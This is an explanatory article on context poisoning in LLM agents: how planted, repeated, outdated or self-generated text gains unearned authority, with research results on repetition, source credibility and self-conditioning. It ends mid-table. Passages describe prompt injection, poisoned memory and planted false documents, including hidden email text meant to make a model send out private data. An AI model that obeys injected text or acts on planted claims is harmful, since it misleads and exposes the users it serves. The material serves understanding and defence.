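# Context poisoning and few-shot poisoning in LLM agents: how repeated or generated content gains unearned authority

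## What is context poisoning?

Context poisoning is a failure of AI agents in which false, outdated or planted text gets into the material an agent works from, and later steps rely on it. An agent here is a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, joined to software that turns some of that text into actions such as a search, an email or a refund. The model's context is all the text it receives for one response, including instructions, documents and the agent's own notes, old results and summaries. A wrong sentence in any of these can gain unearned authority, meaning that later steps treat it as true, permitted or current although no source justifies doing so. The sentence may come from an attacker or from the agent itself.

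### The Pokémon runs

The term spread in large part because of an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, live-streamed the agent in the spring of 2025, using Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the software around it. A second run, with that software left unchanged, took 406.5 hours. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the model family (Gemini Team, 2025), describes both runs, and an appendix covers where the agent got stuck.

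One of these involved a thirsty guard who blocks the player's way. In Pokémon Blue, the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA, which does not exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the two versions. At several points it planned as if it needed the TEA, and it spent "many, many hours" looking for the item or trying to give it to the guard.

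An error like this could last for hours, even though every attempt failed, partly because of how Zhang's program kept the agent's records. The model maintained a written list that included primary, secondary and tertiary goals and contingency plans. Every 100 turns a summary replaced the stored sequence of actions, and every 1,000 turns the model compressed the summaries again. The Gemini Team used the term "context poisoning" for cases where misinformation about the game gets into many parts of these records at once, including the goals and the summary. The misinformation "can often take a very long time to undo", and meanwhile the agent pursues impossible or irrelevant goals. One plan was to walk into a house and out again in the hope that the guard might move. Another was to let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would return it to the nearest Pokémon Center, at the cost of half its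 money, when it could have tried to walk out.

Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini acted as the agent's critic and tried to point out hallucinations (statements the model had made up). It read the same context as the player, so it was hardly an independent check. The Gemini Team names the critic, alongside goal-setting, as a cause of the fixations.

The report counts the TEA episode among the fixations but does not show that TEA entered any particular goal or summary. Popular retellings often connect the two. Drew Breunig's blog post *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (17 June 2025) made that link, offering the tea as an example of a hallucination that might reach the goals list. This reading is plausible, but the underlying evidence consists of observations of one agent, with no count of how often poisoning happened and no comparison run without the goals list.

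For the second run, the model was instructed to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew of the game. Several hallucinations from other Pokémon games did not come back, though the Gemini Team suspects that the model also lost some useful knowledge. This remedy addresses the source of the error, the model's training, but does not change how records are kept. Later models play much better. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that in Zhang's test on Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro won 16 badges and Gemini 2.5 Pro won four. But badges measure skill at the game, and a stronger player could still be relying on a wrong note.

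### From text to action

The program around the model is the harness. It assembles the context, runs the tools and stores whatever memory the agent has. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), a news summary of OpenAI's account of its coding agent Codex, describes the harness as a loop of a kind common to all agents. In outline:

1. The harness builds a context out of standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and any history or notes it holds.
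2. The model predicts text from the whole of that context. The output is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular inputs.
3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and goes back to step 2.

*AgentSentry* (2026), a paper on defending agents, describes the agent loop in symbols. Let c be the context and o the state of the outside world, such as the inbox, calendar and files. The model picks an action from the context alone, a = T_LLM(c). The action then updates both, (c, o) → (T_int(a, c), T_ext(a, o)), where T_int adds the tool's output to the context and T_ext changes the outside world.

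The first equation does not include o, so the real inbox influences the model's choice only through whatever copy of it has reached c. If the inbox changes afterwards, the model keeps basing its choices on the old copy until a tool reads the inbox again. T_int appends content without testing it.

A lot can depend on that copy, because users leave decisions open. *ARGUS* (2026), another paper on defences, gives the example of a request that doesn't specify which bill to pay, so the agent decides from the context.

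Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it can handle in one call, including both input and output. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. Many harnesses therefore use compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the long history so that the agent can continue. The summary sometimes omits a rule that the history contained.

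Other text comes from storage. In retrieval, the harness searches a collection of documents or notes and pastes the best matches into the context. Persistent memory consists of notes or records that the harness keeps and adds to later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, models it as M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where U updates the earlier memory M_{t−1} with τ_t, the record of session t. In a later session, the harness retrieves part of M and adds it to the user's request before the model starts to reason. An error in one session's record can therefore enter a later session as background.

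Developers also put few-shot examples, or demonstrations, into the context. These are worked cases for the model to imitate, such as old refund requests with the decision staff made on each. Few-shot poisoning occurs when the model follows examples that are wrong, outdated or planted. It is a form of context poisoning that can occur without any false statement about the case at hand.

### Why authority is hard to track

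Every message in the context is labeled with a role, which shows whether it came from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the model or a tool. The roles are supposed to form a ranking, in which system instructions outrank the user's and the model should treat tool results as information rather than commands. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives everything as one continuous stream of tokens. The role labels are part of that stream, and the model respects them only as far as training has taught it to.

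Developers do train models to put higher-ranking instructions first. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions in agents, describes how researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on aligned and conflicting instructions until it ignored the lower-ranking ones. Results across the field are uneven. When *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) set system instructions against user instructions in eight models, some favoured the system, some favoured the user, and in others the role made no difference. The conflicts concerned formatting, wording and style, which a program can score exactly, so the results may not predict how models handle conflicts about payments.

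Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different role marks and trained a classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which mark surrounded a word. Since the text was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the mark. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. The passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct marks, 83% without any marks, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as the user's words. The score depended on the style of the passage and hardly at all on the marks, a pattern the researchers also found in other models.

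Even a model that respected roles perfectly could trust the wrong content, because the role ranking only governs who may give orders. *Position, Role or Label?* reports that the format guide for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, ranks roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool, where "assistant" means the model's own earlier output. This order is sensible for commands but would often be wrong for facts, since a fresh database result ought to outrank a guess the model made an hour ago. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, 2026) found a related gap, with several models resisting unauthorised tool actions more reliably than injected instructions to alter factual content.

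To assess facts, an agent would need to know the provenance of each piece of text (where it came from and how it has changed since) and its verification status (whether anyone has checked the claim, and who). Neither is clear from the wording, since "The buyer paid on 3 March" reads the same whether it comes from the payment system, from the buyer, or from a model filling a gap. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) examined how Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code assemble their contexts, and found sources that include files of old dialogue, configuration files and skills that the agent discovers while running. Some of these apply to all of a user's projects and some to a single session. A harness can label each piece, but the label is also text, and it is lost in a summary unless the model copies it.

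### Three kinds of unearned authority

An unverified claim in an agent's context can pass for true. In *Why short context fails*, a lesson on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, a customer called Nick asks for a refund on his tickets without mentioning that he bought them resale from another fan. The agent assumes, without asking, that he bought them from the platform, and tells him he is eligible for a full refund. The assumption then stays in the context as if it were an established fact.

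An agent can mistake a statement for permission. Suppose a colleague has written in Nick's file that "a refund should be fine here", and the agent pays it. The note may accurately record what the colleague thought, but it authorises the payment only if the colleague had the power to approve refunds, meant to approve this one, and has not since withdrawn the approval.

An agent can treat an outdated record as current. For example, it might look up a resale price on Monday, find $120, and quote $120 to a buyer on Thursday. The price was correct on Monday but has since changed.

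These failures are worth distinguishing because they call for different checks. Monday's price would match Monday's log, so only a new lookup would help. Proving that the colleague wrote the sentence doesn't show that the colleague is allowed to approve refunds. One line of text can also fail in more than one way. For example, an approval may have been genuine but since expired. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, groups false premises, assumed confirmations and stale records in a single category because in each case the agent skipped a check it could have made. That grouping is reasonable for a test suite, but someone repairing an agent needs to know which check it skipped.

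Few-shot examples can introduce all of these errors at once, because an old worked case contains facts, an approval and a state of the world. "Example laundering" is a descriptive label, not an established research term, for copying an old example's approval, price or external state into a new decision as if somebody had just checked it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes the closest named concept, "endogenous authorization laundering", in which an agent's own memory creates a permission that the underlying history does not contain. That concept covers only memory and permissions, not prices or worked examples.

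### How the term changed

The poison metaphor was already in common use when the Gemini report appeared. On 18 June 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, quoted a user of the forum Hacker News who complained that models "poison their own context" and proposed the name "context rot" for the decline in output quality as a context fills with dead ends. About a week after his first post, Breunig generalized the Pokémon anecdote in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*. He defined context poisoning as what happens when an error, such as a hallucination, enters the context and the agent keeps referring back to it. This definition doesn't require an attacker. He listed poisoning alongside context distraction (the history grows so long that the model relies on it and neglects its training), context confusion (unnecessary material makes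 the answer worse) and context clash (parts of the context contradict each other).

Security researchers then adopted the same term for deliberate attacks. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add the first 14 entries specific to agents, including *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. In this technique, adversaries manipulate an agent's context to change its behaviour persistently, through either its memory or a continuing chat thread. Microsoft (2026) used this category for attempts by 31 companies to plant favourable memories of themselves in people's AI assistants. The security foundation OWASP lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" among its top ten risks for agents. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), OWASP identifies the core issue as an agent carrying untrusted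 input forward.

The accidental sense is still in use, as in the lesson about Nick, and the search-software company Elastic stretches the term to cover outdated and even irrelevant information. So two documents on "context poisoning" may have little in common, and a count of incidents under MITRE's definition would leave out the Pokémon agent.

Context poisoning differs from training data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model and so changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour for every user. Context poisoning does not change the weights, so a new session with a clean context is free of it unless persistent memory brings the bad text back. MITRE's *Memory* is slightly unclear on this point because it refers to changes that persist in the model, but it also places the memories in a database belonging to the individual user.

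Prompt injection overlaps more closely with context poisoning. In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or an email. The Gemini Team covered it under security, not in the Pokémon appendix, and tested for it with emails whose hidden text tried to make the model send out a user's private information. Such an attack can do its harm in one step without affecting later ones. It becomes context poisoning when the injected text stays in the context and later steps rely on it. MITRE's *Thread* treats injection as a way in and the altered conversation as the lasting result.

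Poisoning can also work without injected instructions. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers documents that an attacker places where an agent's tools will find them, including documents that contain only false information. For example, a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss a planted price list with wrong prices, because the list contains no commands.

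## Does repeating a claim make a model accept it?

An agent can read a wrong price in a document, read it again in an email that quotes the document, and then repeat it in its own notes on the email. The three statements agree, but their agreement would be good evidence only if they had separate sources. Many language models give copies a lot of weight anyway, although the effect differs greatly between models.

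### What a copy is worth

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging the models. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before any report of it arrives (its prior probability), and that a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and each independent report multiplies the odds by three:

- One report gives odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.
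- Two reports give 9 to 4, or about 69%.
- Three reports give 27 to 4, or about 87%.

Now suppose one person wrote a report and two others copied it without checking. They would have copied it whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at about 43%. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports would put it at 87%. An agent that acts on any claim it considers more likely true than false would therefore act on this one only if it made that mistake.

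Two reports are independent, in the sense used here, if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one report is wrong doesn't change how likely the other is to be wrong. Reports from two clerks who consult the same faulty database are not independent, even if the clerks have never met.

Many real cases lie between a fresh report and a pure copy. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for measurements whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of ρ between any two. Together, k such measurements carry as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three measurements therefore count as three if ρ is 0, one and a half if ρ is 0.5, and one if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number would count as no more than two. Ignoring every report after the first can therefore also be a mistake, since a clerk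 who phones the bank before copying a colleague's note has added some evidence.

### Repetition against a better source

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether repetition can outweigh the standing of a source. The study used 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers built 7,440 conflicts, each a pair of tables that disagreed on one value, such as a person's nationality. The tables described fictional people, buildings, companies and other things, so the models could not know the answer, and both values were equally plausible. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account.

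The model had to choose between the two values, A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. They defined source preference as P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources), averaged over the conflicts and over both orders of the tables. A preference of 10 means naming the sources raised the probability of A by 10 percentage points on average.

With one table on each side, the models ranked sources in much the same way. Government came first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side extra support in three ways, and measured how far the preference moved on average:

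- Showing the same account's table twice moved it by 30.04 points.
- Showing two identical tables from two different accounts moved it by 33.90 points.
- Naming two accounts above a single table moved it by 6.17 points.

In both arrangements with a second table, every model came to favour the social media value over the government's. A careful reader would ignore a reprint and give some credit to a second account, however the page presents it. The models responded mostly to the repeated text. A second account's table moved them only about four points more than a reprint did, and naming the second account without reprinting the table had little effect.

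The sources still had some influence, since repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source. But a model's stated opinion of a source doesn't reliably predict how it will treat that source's claims. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer significantly contradicted the preference the model had shown when resolving conflicts.

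A prompt telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Training a model to disregard repetition worked better. The researchers froze one copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained a second copy to give the same answer probabilities with a repeated table as the frozen copy gave without the repetition. The training objective was 0.2 × D₁ + 0.8 × D₂, where D₁ and D₂ measure how far the second copy's probabilities differ from the frozen copy's when the second copy is given a conflict without and with repetition.

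This training, combined with a prompt to consider the sources, cut the effect of repetition by 78.3% in conflicts between government and social media, from 33.2 points to 7.2. The untrained model's preference for government was only 3.4 points, so repetition easily outweighed it. In conflicts between a government table and one with no source, the effect fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, but the model kept only 72.5% of its original preference for the government table.

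The training used newspapers and individuals and the test used government and social media, so the model had learned more than a rule about particular sources. But this was one small model reading tidy tables, and Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the method carries over to more realistic settings. They also note that deleting the duplicate table would have solved the problem in their experiment, but duplicates are harder to find in real collections. All 13 models also had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, whereas agents often reason that way before they act.

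### Paraphrases and distinct documents

Real documents often repeat each other in different words. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) studied this with GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. It also includes 15,058 web documents that support one side or the other. Each model first answered from what it had learned in training. Naphade then gave it up to ten documents that all opposed its answer, either distinct documents or rewordings of a single one, and checked whether the answer changed.

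| Model | Answer changed, distinct documents | Answer changed, paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents in all four models, although by the Bayesian standard they should have changed fewer. When an answer did change, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

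Some of the gap may come from writing quality, because a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were paragraphs scraped from the web. Schuster's experiment avoided this problem by using identical tables, but it did not compare copies with new arguments.

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) compared the effect of repeating a record exactly with that of adding different records that support the same answer. They started with three records, one supporting an answer and two opposing it. They then either showed the supporting record four times or added three different supporting records. On a collection of evidence sorted by human annotators, four copies raised the share of trials in which Qwen3-8B chose the supported answer by 41.8 percentage points, and four different records raised it by 44.1. For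 Mistral-7B, the increases were 49.0 and 60.9 points. Different records had the larger average effect in all eight combinations of model and collection, but the advantage was under five points in four of them.

Exact copies did slightly worse than new evidence in this experiment, while paraphrases did better in Naphade's. One possible explanation is that models partly discount text they have already seen word for word. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this, since exact repetitions had much less effect in most of the models it covers than a formula for the effect of a single message would predict. This finding is compatible with the strong effects in the other experiments, because a copy can count for less than a fresh report and still change a close decision. The paper also reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches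 a wrong answer they already find plausible, so tests that plant arbitrary wrong values may understate the danger.

Naphade also found that changing a model's answer took more additional documents when the context already contained one document for each answer. In that setting, the effect of additional paraphrases shrank faster than that of additional distinct documents. But only Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave paraphrases less weight. In the smaller models, paraphrases sometimes still had more influence than distinct documents. This partial protection also depends on the context containing an opposing document, and a planted refund policy may be the only document on its subject that the agent retrieves.

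The order of the documents had a modest effect in these tests. With one document on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first.

An agent may not be able to catch the problem by explaining itself. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one on only 26% of 200 questions. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their average probabilities by less than half a percentage point. In the published prompts, though, that request came after the model had answered, so the result provides little evidence about models that reason first.

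### The illusory truth effect

Psychologists have known since 1977 that people show a similar pattern, called the illusory truth effect. People rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, even though the earlier exposure gave them no evidence for it. Tests of this effect use ratings of single statements, whereas the experiments above made models choose between opposing answers.

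An early study of models, *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023), found that earlier exposure to a statement raised its truth rating. On a scale from 1 to 6, the rating of a middling statement rose by 0.26 points among 1,000 people and by 0.54 points in a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance did not rise for the people or the model.

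Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reran the test with four newer models and found no common pattern. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The 336,000 ratings covered importance, interest and sentiment as well as truth, so the researchers could separate illusory truth from mere exposure, in which familiarity raises ratings of every kind. The table gives the average difference between repeated and new statements.

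| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.977 | +0.607 | +0.083 | +0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.012 | +1.184 | +0.534 | +0.380 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.097 | −0.149 | −0.107 | −0.322 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.041 | +0.003 | −0.256 | −0.080 |

In Gemma-3-4B, repetition raised truth ratings more than any other rating, which fits the illusory truth effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, importance ratings rose even more than truth ratings, so Bouleimen and colleagues classify the result as mere exposure. The distinction matters for psychology, but an agent that relies on Qwen's truth ratings would be misled either way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on truth ratings was very small. In GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, it was not statistically significant, and the model rated repeated statements as slightly less interesting.

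Repetition raised the ratings of implausible statements most. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted the line r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 4), where r is a statement's average rating when new and r′ is its average rating when repeated. In one of the settings for Gemma-3-4B, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt was −0.365. With those values, a statement rated 2 when new would be rated about 3.6 when repeated, while one rated 6 would be rated about 6.1.

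Newer or larger models may still be susceptible to repetition, despite the null result for GPT-5-nano. Bouleimen and colleagues cite work by Geng and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-5 showed a 54.7% shift in its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion, although discussion involves arguments as well as repetition. All four models in the illusory truth test were small. They were also playing the part of a social media user, so some of the effect may have come from imitating human users, and the results may not carry over to an agent with a different task, such as checking an invoice. The surrounding posts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statements themselves.

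### Counting copies once

If models can't be relied on to discount copies, the harness can do it before the model reads them. Liu, Zhou and Wang developed a method for this called record grouping. A person or program first groups all records that derive from the same source. The harness then removes exact copies within each group, joins the remaining passages, and gives the model one record per group.

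Let P be the grouping and S_G the set of distinct passages in group G. The total evidence is E(P) = Σ a(S_G), summed over the groups in P, where a(S_G) is the limited weight given to S_G. Another copy of a passage doesn't change S_G, so E stays the same. A new passage from the same source can change its group's weight but cannot add another term to the sum.

The right way to group sources depends on the claim. Two news articles may take a sales figure from the same press release but report independently on whether the product works. They form one group for the sales figure and two for whether the product works.

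The formula guarantees only that each group gets one place in the model's input. How a model responds to that input has to be tested, and Liu and colleagues measured what happens when the grouping is wrong. They took 160 words from one document and presented them as either one record or four, keeping the words in the same order. Splitting the document raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10.27 to 32.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the collection. Merging passages from four separate documents into one record lowered the probability by 9.13 to 31.79 points. Hiding real agreement can therefore do as much harm as creating false agreement. In the Bayesian example, a false split raises the probability from 43% to 87%, and a false merge lowers it from 87% to 43%.

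Four records also add headers and labels, which could affect the model by themselves. When the researchers gave both versions the same headers and the same length, the effects shrank to between 0.63 and 13.33 points. They were still in the expected direction in all 16 comparisons, and 12 were statistically clear.

The models behaved less predictably with reworded material. Liu and colleagues wrote four texts in different genres from a single marketing brief for a fictional product, and presented them as one record or as four. Four records raised the probability of the promoted answer by 18.46 points in Qwen3-8B and by 27.44 in Phi-4-mini, but lowered it by 4.44 in Mistral-7B. With four texts from independent sources, the effect could depend mostly on order. Using four records instead of one raised the probability for Qwen3-8B by 41.43 points in one order and lowered it by 49.92 in the other.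 Averaging the two orders hides most of this effect, but an agent receives the records in only one order.

Telling the model about the groups is simpler than merging the records, but it worked poorly. Liu and colleagues labelled the copies and added a rule that records from the same unit count once. The rule brought a clear improvement of at least five points in three of the eight combinations of model and collection, but in two others the copies became slightly more influential. Schuster also found that a prompt is a weak remedy for repetition.

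Someone still has to find the groups, and programs that look for identical text or many shared word sequences missed every group of reworded marketing texts. A program that compares sentences by meaning found all the groups and kept the independent texts separate. But the researchers wrote these texts from templates, and they treat the result as a basic check. In ordinary use, two independent witnesses may describe the same event in sentences with very similar meanings, and such a program could wrongly group them together.

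Liu and colleagues prove that no method that reads only the text can always get the grouping right. Suppose two records both read "The buyer paid on 3 March". In one case two clerks each checked the bank account, and in the other the second clerk copied the first. The text is the same in both cases, so any rule based on it must group the records the same way and be wrong in one of them. A harness can avoid this guesswork for copies it makes itself, including the agent's own notes and summaries, by recording where each came from. It can't do this for copying that happened earlier, as when ten websites republish one press release before the agent begins its search.

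## Does a model trust its own earlier text?

As an agent works, its context fills with text its own model wrote, such as replies, plans and running totals. This text can mislead the agent in two ways. The model may favour it over a better source that contradicts it, or mistakes in the text may make new mistakes more likely, even when the agent consults no other source. Researchers have studied these two effects with very different experiments, and the evidence for the second is stronger.

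### Generated passages against retrieved ones

Two papers from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about whether models prefer model-written text. Both tested models that newer ones have long since replaced, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the difference between the designs is still useful.

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested models on questions accompanied by two passages of about 100 words each, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a language model in response to the question. The researchers kept only the questions for which one passage led to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. On real Google search queries, GPT-4 answered 91.3% correctly when the generated passage was the right one, and 17.7% when the Wikipedia passage was. The models also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

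GPT-3.5 favored generated passages over Wikipedia passages even when both disagreed with what it remembered from training. On questions where its answer from memory differed from both passages' answers and the generated passage was wrong, it gave the generated passage's answer 67.8% of the time and the Wikipedia passage's answer 12.9% of the time.

Two properties of the generated passages help explain this. They resembled the question more closely than the retrieved passages did, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. They were also complete, whereas the retrieved passages often began or ended mid-thought. The researchers measured preference as (g − r) / (g + r), where g and r are the shares of answers that match the generated and the retrieved passage. A score of 1 means the model always followed the generated passage, and 0 means no preference. When the researchers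 had the model write a longer passage and cut it to the usual length, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama-2-13B.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 paraphrase human-written passages. When both versions contained the correct answer, the models showed little preference for their own, and Llama 2 leaned towards the human one. When the researchers put a false answer into the model's version and left the human version true, the models gave the true answer in 67% to 81% of cases. The order of the passages mattered more than who had written them, since about two-thirds of the time GPT-3.5 relied on whichever passage came first.

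The models did favour model-written text when they rated the passages' quality. GPT-3.5 gave its own paraphrases of one collection an average of 4.13 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for the originals. An agent that treats its own text fairly when reading may still favour it when grading.

Another test by Chen and colleagues partly reconciles the two papers. Using a sample of 100 passages, they had the models write directly from a question and its answer, without a human passage to paraphrase. GPT-3.5 preferred these passages 86% of the time on one collection and 75% on the other, but Llama 2 showed no consistent preference. So GPT-3.5 seems to have responded to how closely a passage fitted the question, not to who wrote it. An agent could still favour its own notes and plans, because it writes them for the task in hand and they probably fit that task better than a page from a manual does, whether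 or not they are right. Neither paper tested notes like these.

Model-written text may also have an advantage in retrieval, before the answering model reads anything. Developers often train retrievers, the programs that search for documents, on examples of documents that are relevant to a query. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that this training gave retrievers a consistent preference for model-written passages, even when they had shown little or none before. Making the model-written passages longer than the human ones reduced the preference, often substantially, but did not eliminate it. These results don't show whether an agent is more likely to accept model-written text once it has been retrieved.

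### When one error makes the next more likely

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Now suppose an earlier error in the context lowers its accuracy to 95% per step. Its chance of completing the next 20 steps without an error is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

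*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a general formula for how the chance of an error-free run falls with length. If accuracy is p at every step, that chance falls to s after about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. It reaches 50% after 69 steps at 99% accuracy and after 14 steps at 95%. The researchers wanted to know whether accuracy stays constant, as the formula assumes.

Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the total was 40 and the next word was worth −12, the correct reply was 28. The model needed no other knowledge and didn't have to plan. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of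 having made no errors when it answered without reasoning first.

Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't make every later turn count as a failure. Accuracy on individual turns still declined as the task went on. The growing length of the context or the errors in it could have caused this decline.

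To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when every past reply was correct, so the length of the history caused part of the drop. With the length unchanged, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

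Larger models coped better with long histories but not with errors in them. Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of wrong replies rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning has the same cause as learning from few-shot examples. A model continues the pattern in its context, so a history full of wrong sums leads to more wrong sums. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, so size alone may not fix the problem.

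Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, did much better. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode remained stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect. The training may have taught thinking models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. It may also have helped that the program removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked on each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

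A shorter history also helped. Gemma-3-12B kept going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and it did better with smaller windows, which contained fewer old errors. Limiting the history works here because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. It would fail on a task where a rule from the first message still applies at turn 100.

Prompting the model in each turn to check its last total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum was less successful. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used so much text that they ran out of context window sooner and then did worse. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors during the check. A shorter window avoids this checking, which is itself a long task that the model can get wrong.

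Keeping a running total is much simpler than most tasks people give agents, so Sinha and colleagues also examined failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failed runs on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). These estimates rest on their reading of the annotations, which can't establish that the early mistakes caused the later ones.

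### A wrong value carried forward

Sinha and colleagues also split their task into parts. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and adding pairs of them, but slowly got worse at keeping a running total, even when they received each number directly. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) went further and scored several parts of one task at once. Qwen3-8B, a small model with its thinking mode off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it wrote how many it had processed so far, copied a code and added two integers. If the code had occurred before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. Its own answers, right or wrong, went back into its context.

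Over 20 runs and 8,000 steps, the counter made no errors, and the sums stayed about as accurate as at the start. But the error rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. Some of the late cases were harder, because a code can reappear after a gap of 300 steps only once the run is that long. The model also began to report new codes as duplicates. Self-conditioning probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because the error rate also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. That comparison is weak evidence, since it included only five late errors on each of the two computers that ran the test.

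Serval then raised the counter by 10 in one line of the model's own output, shortly after step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the false number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. Under Sinha's scoring, each of those later lines would be correct, because each adds one to the line before. This failure is different from self-conditioning. An agent that carries a bank balance forward in this way could do every later calculation correctly and still report the wrong balance.

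An outside reminder fixed the problem. When every later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The reminder also worked under harder conditions, in which Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message:

| Addition to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counter error, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Correct count before each message | 0 |
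| Neutral text of the same length | 19 |
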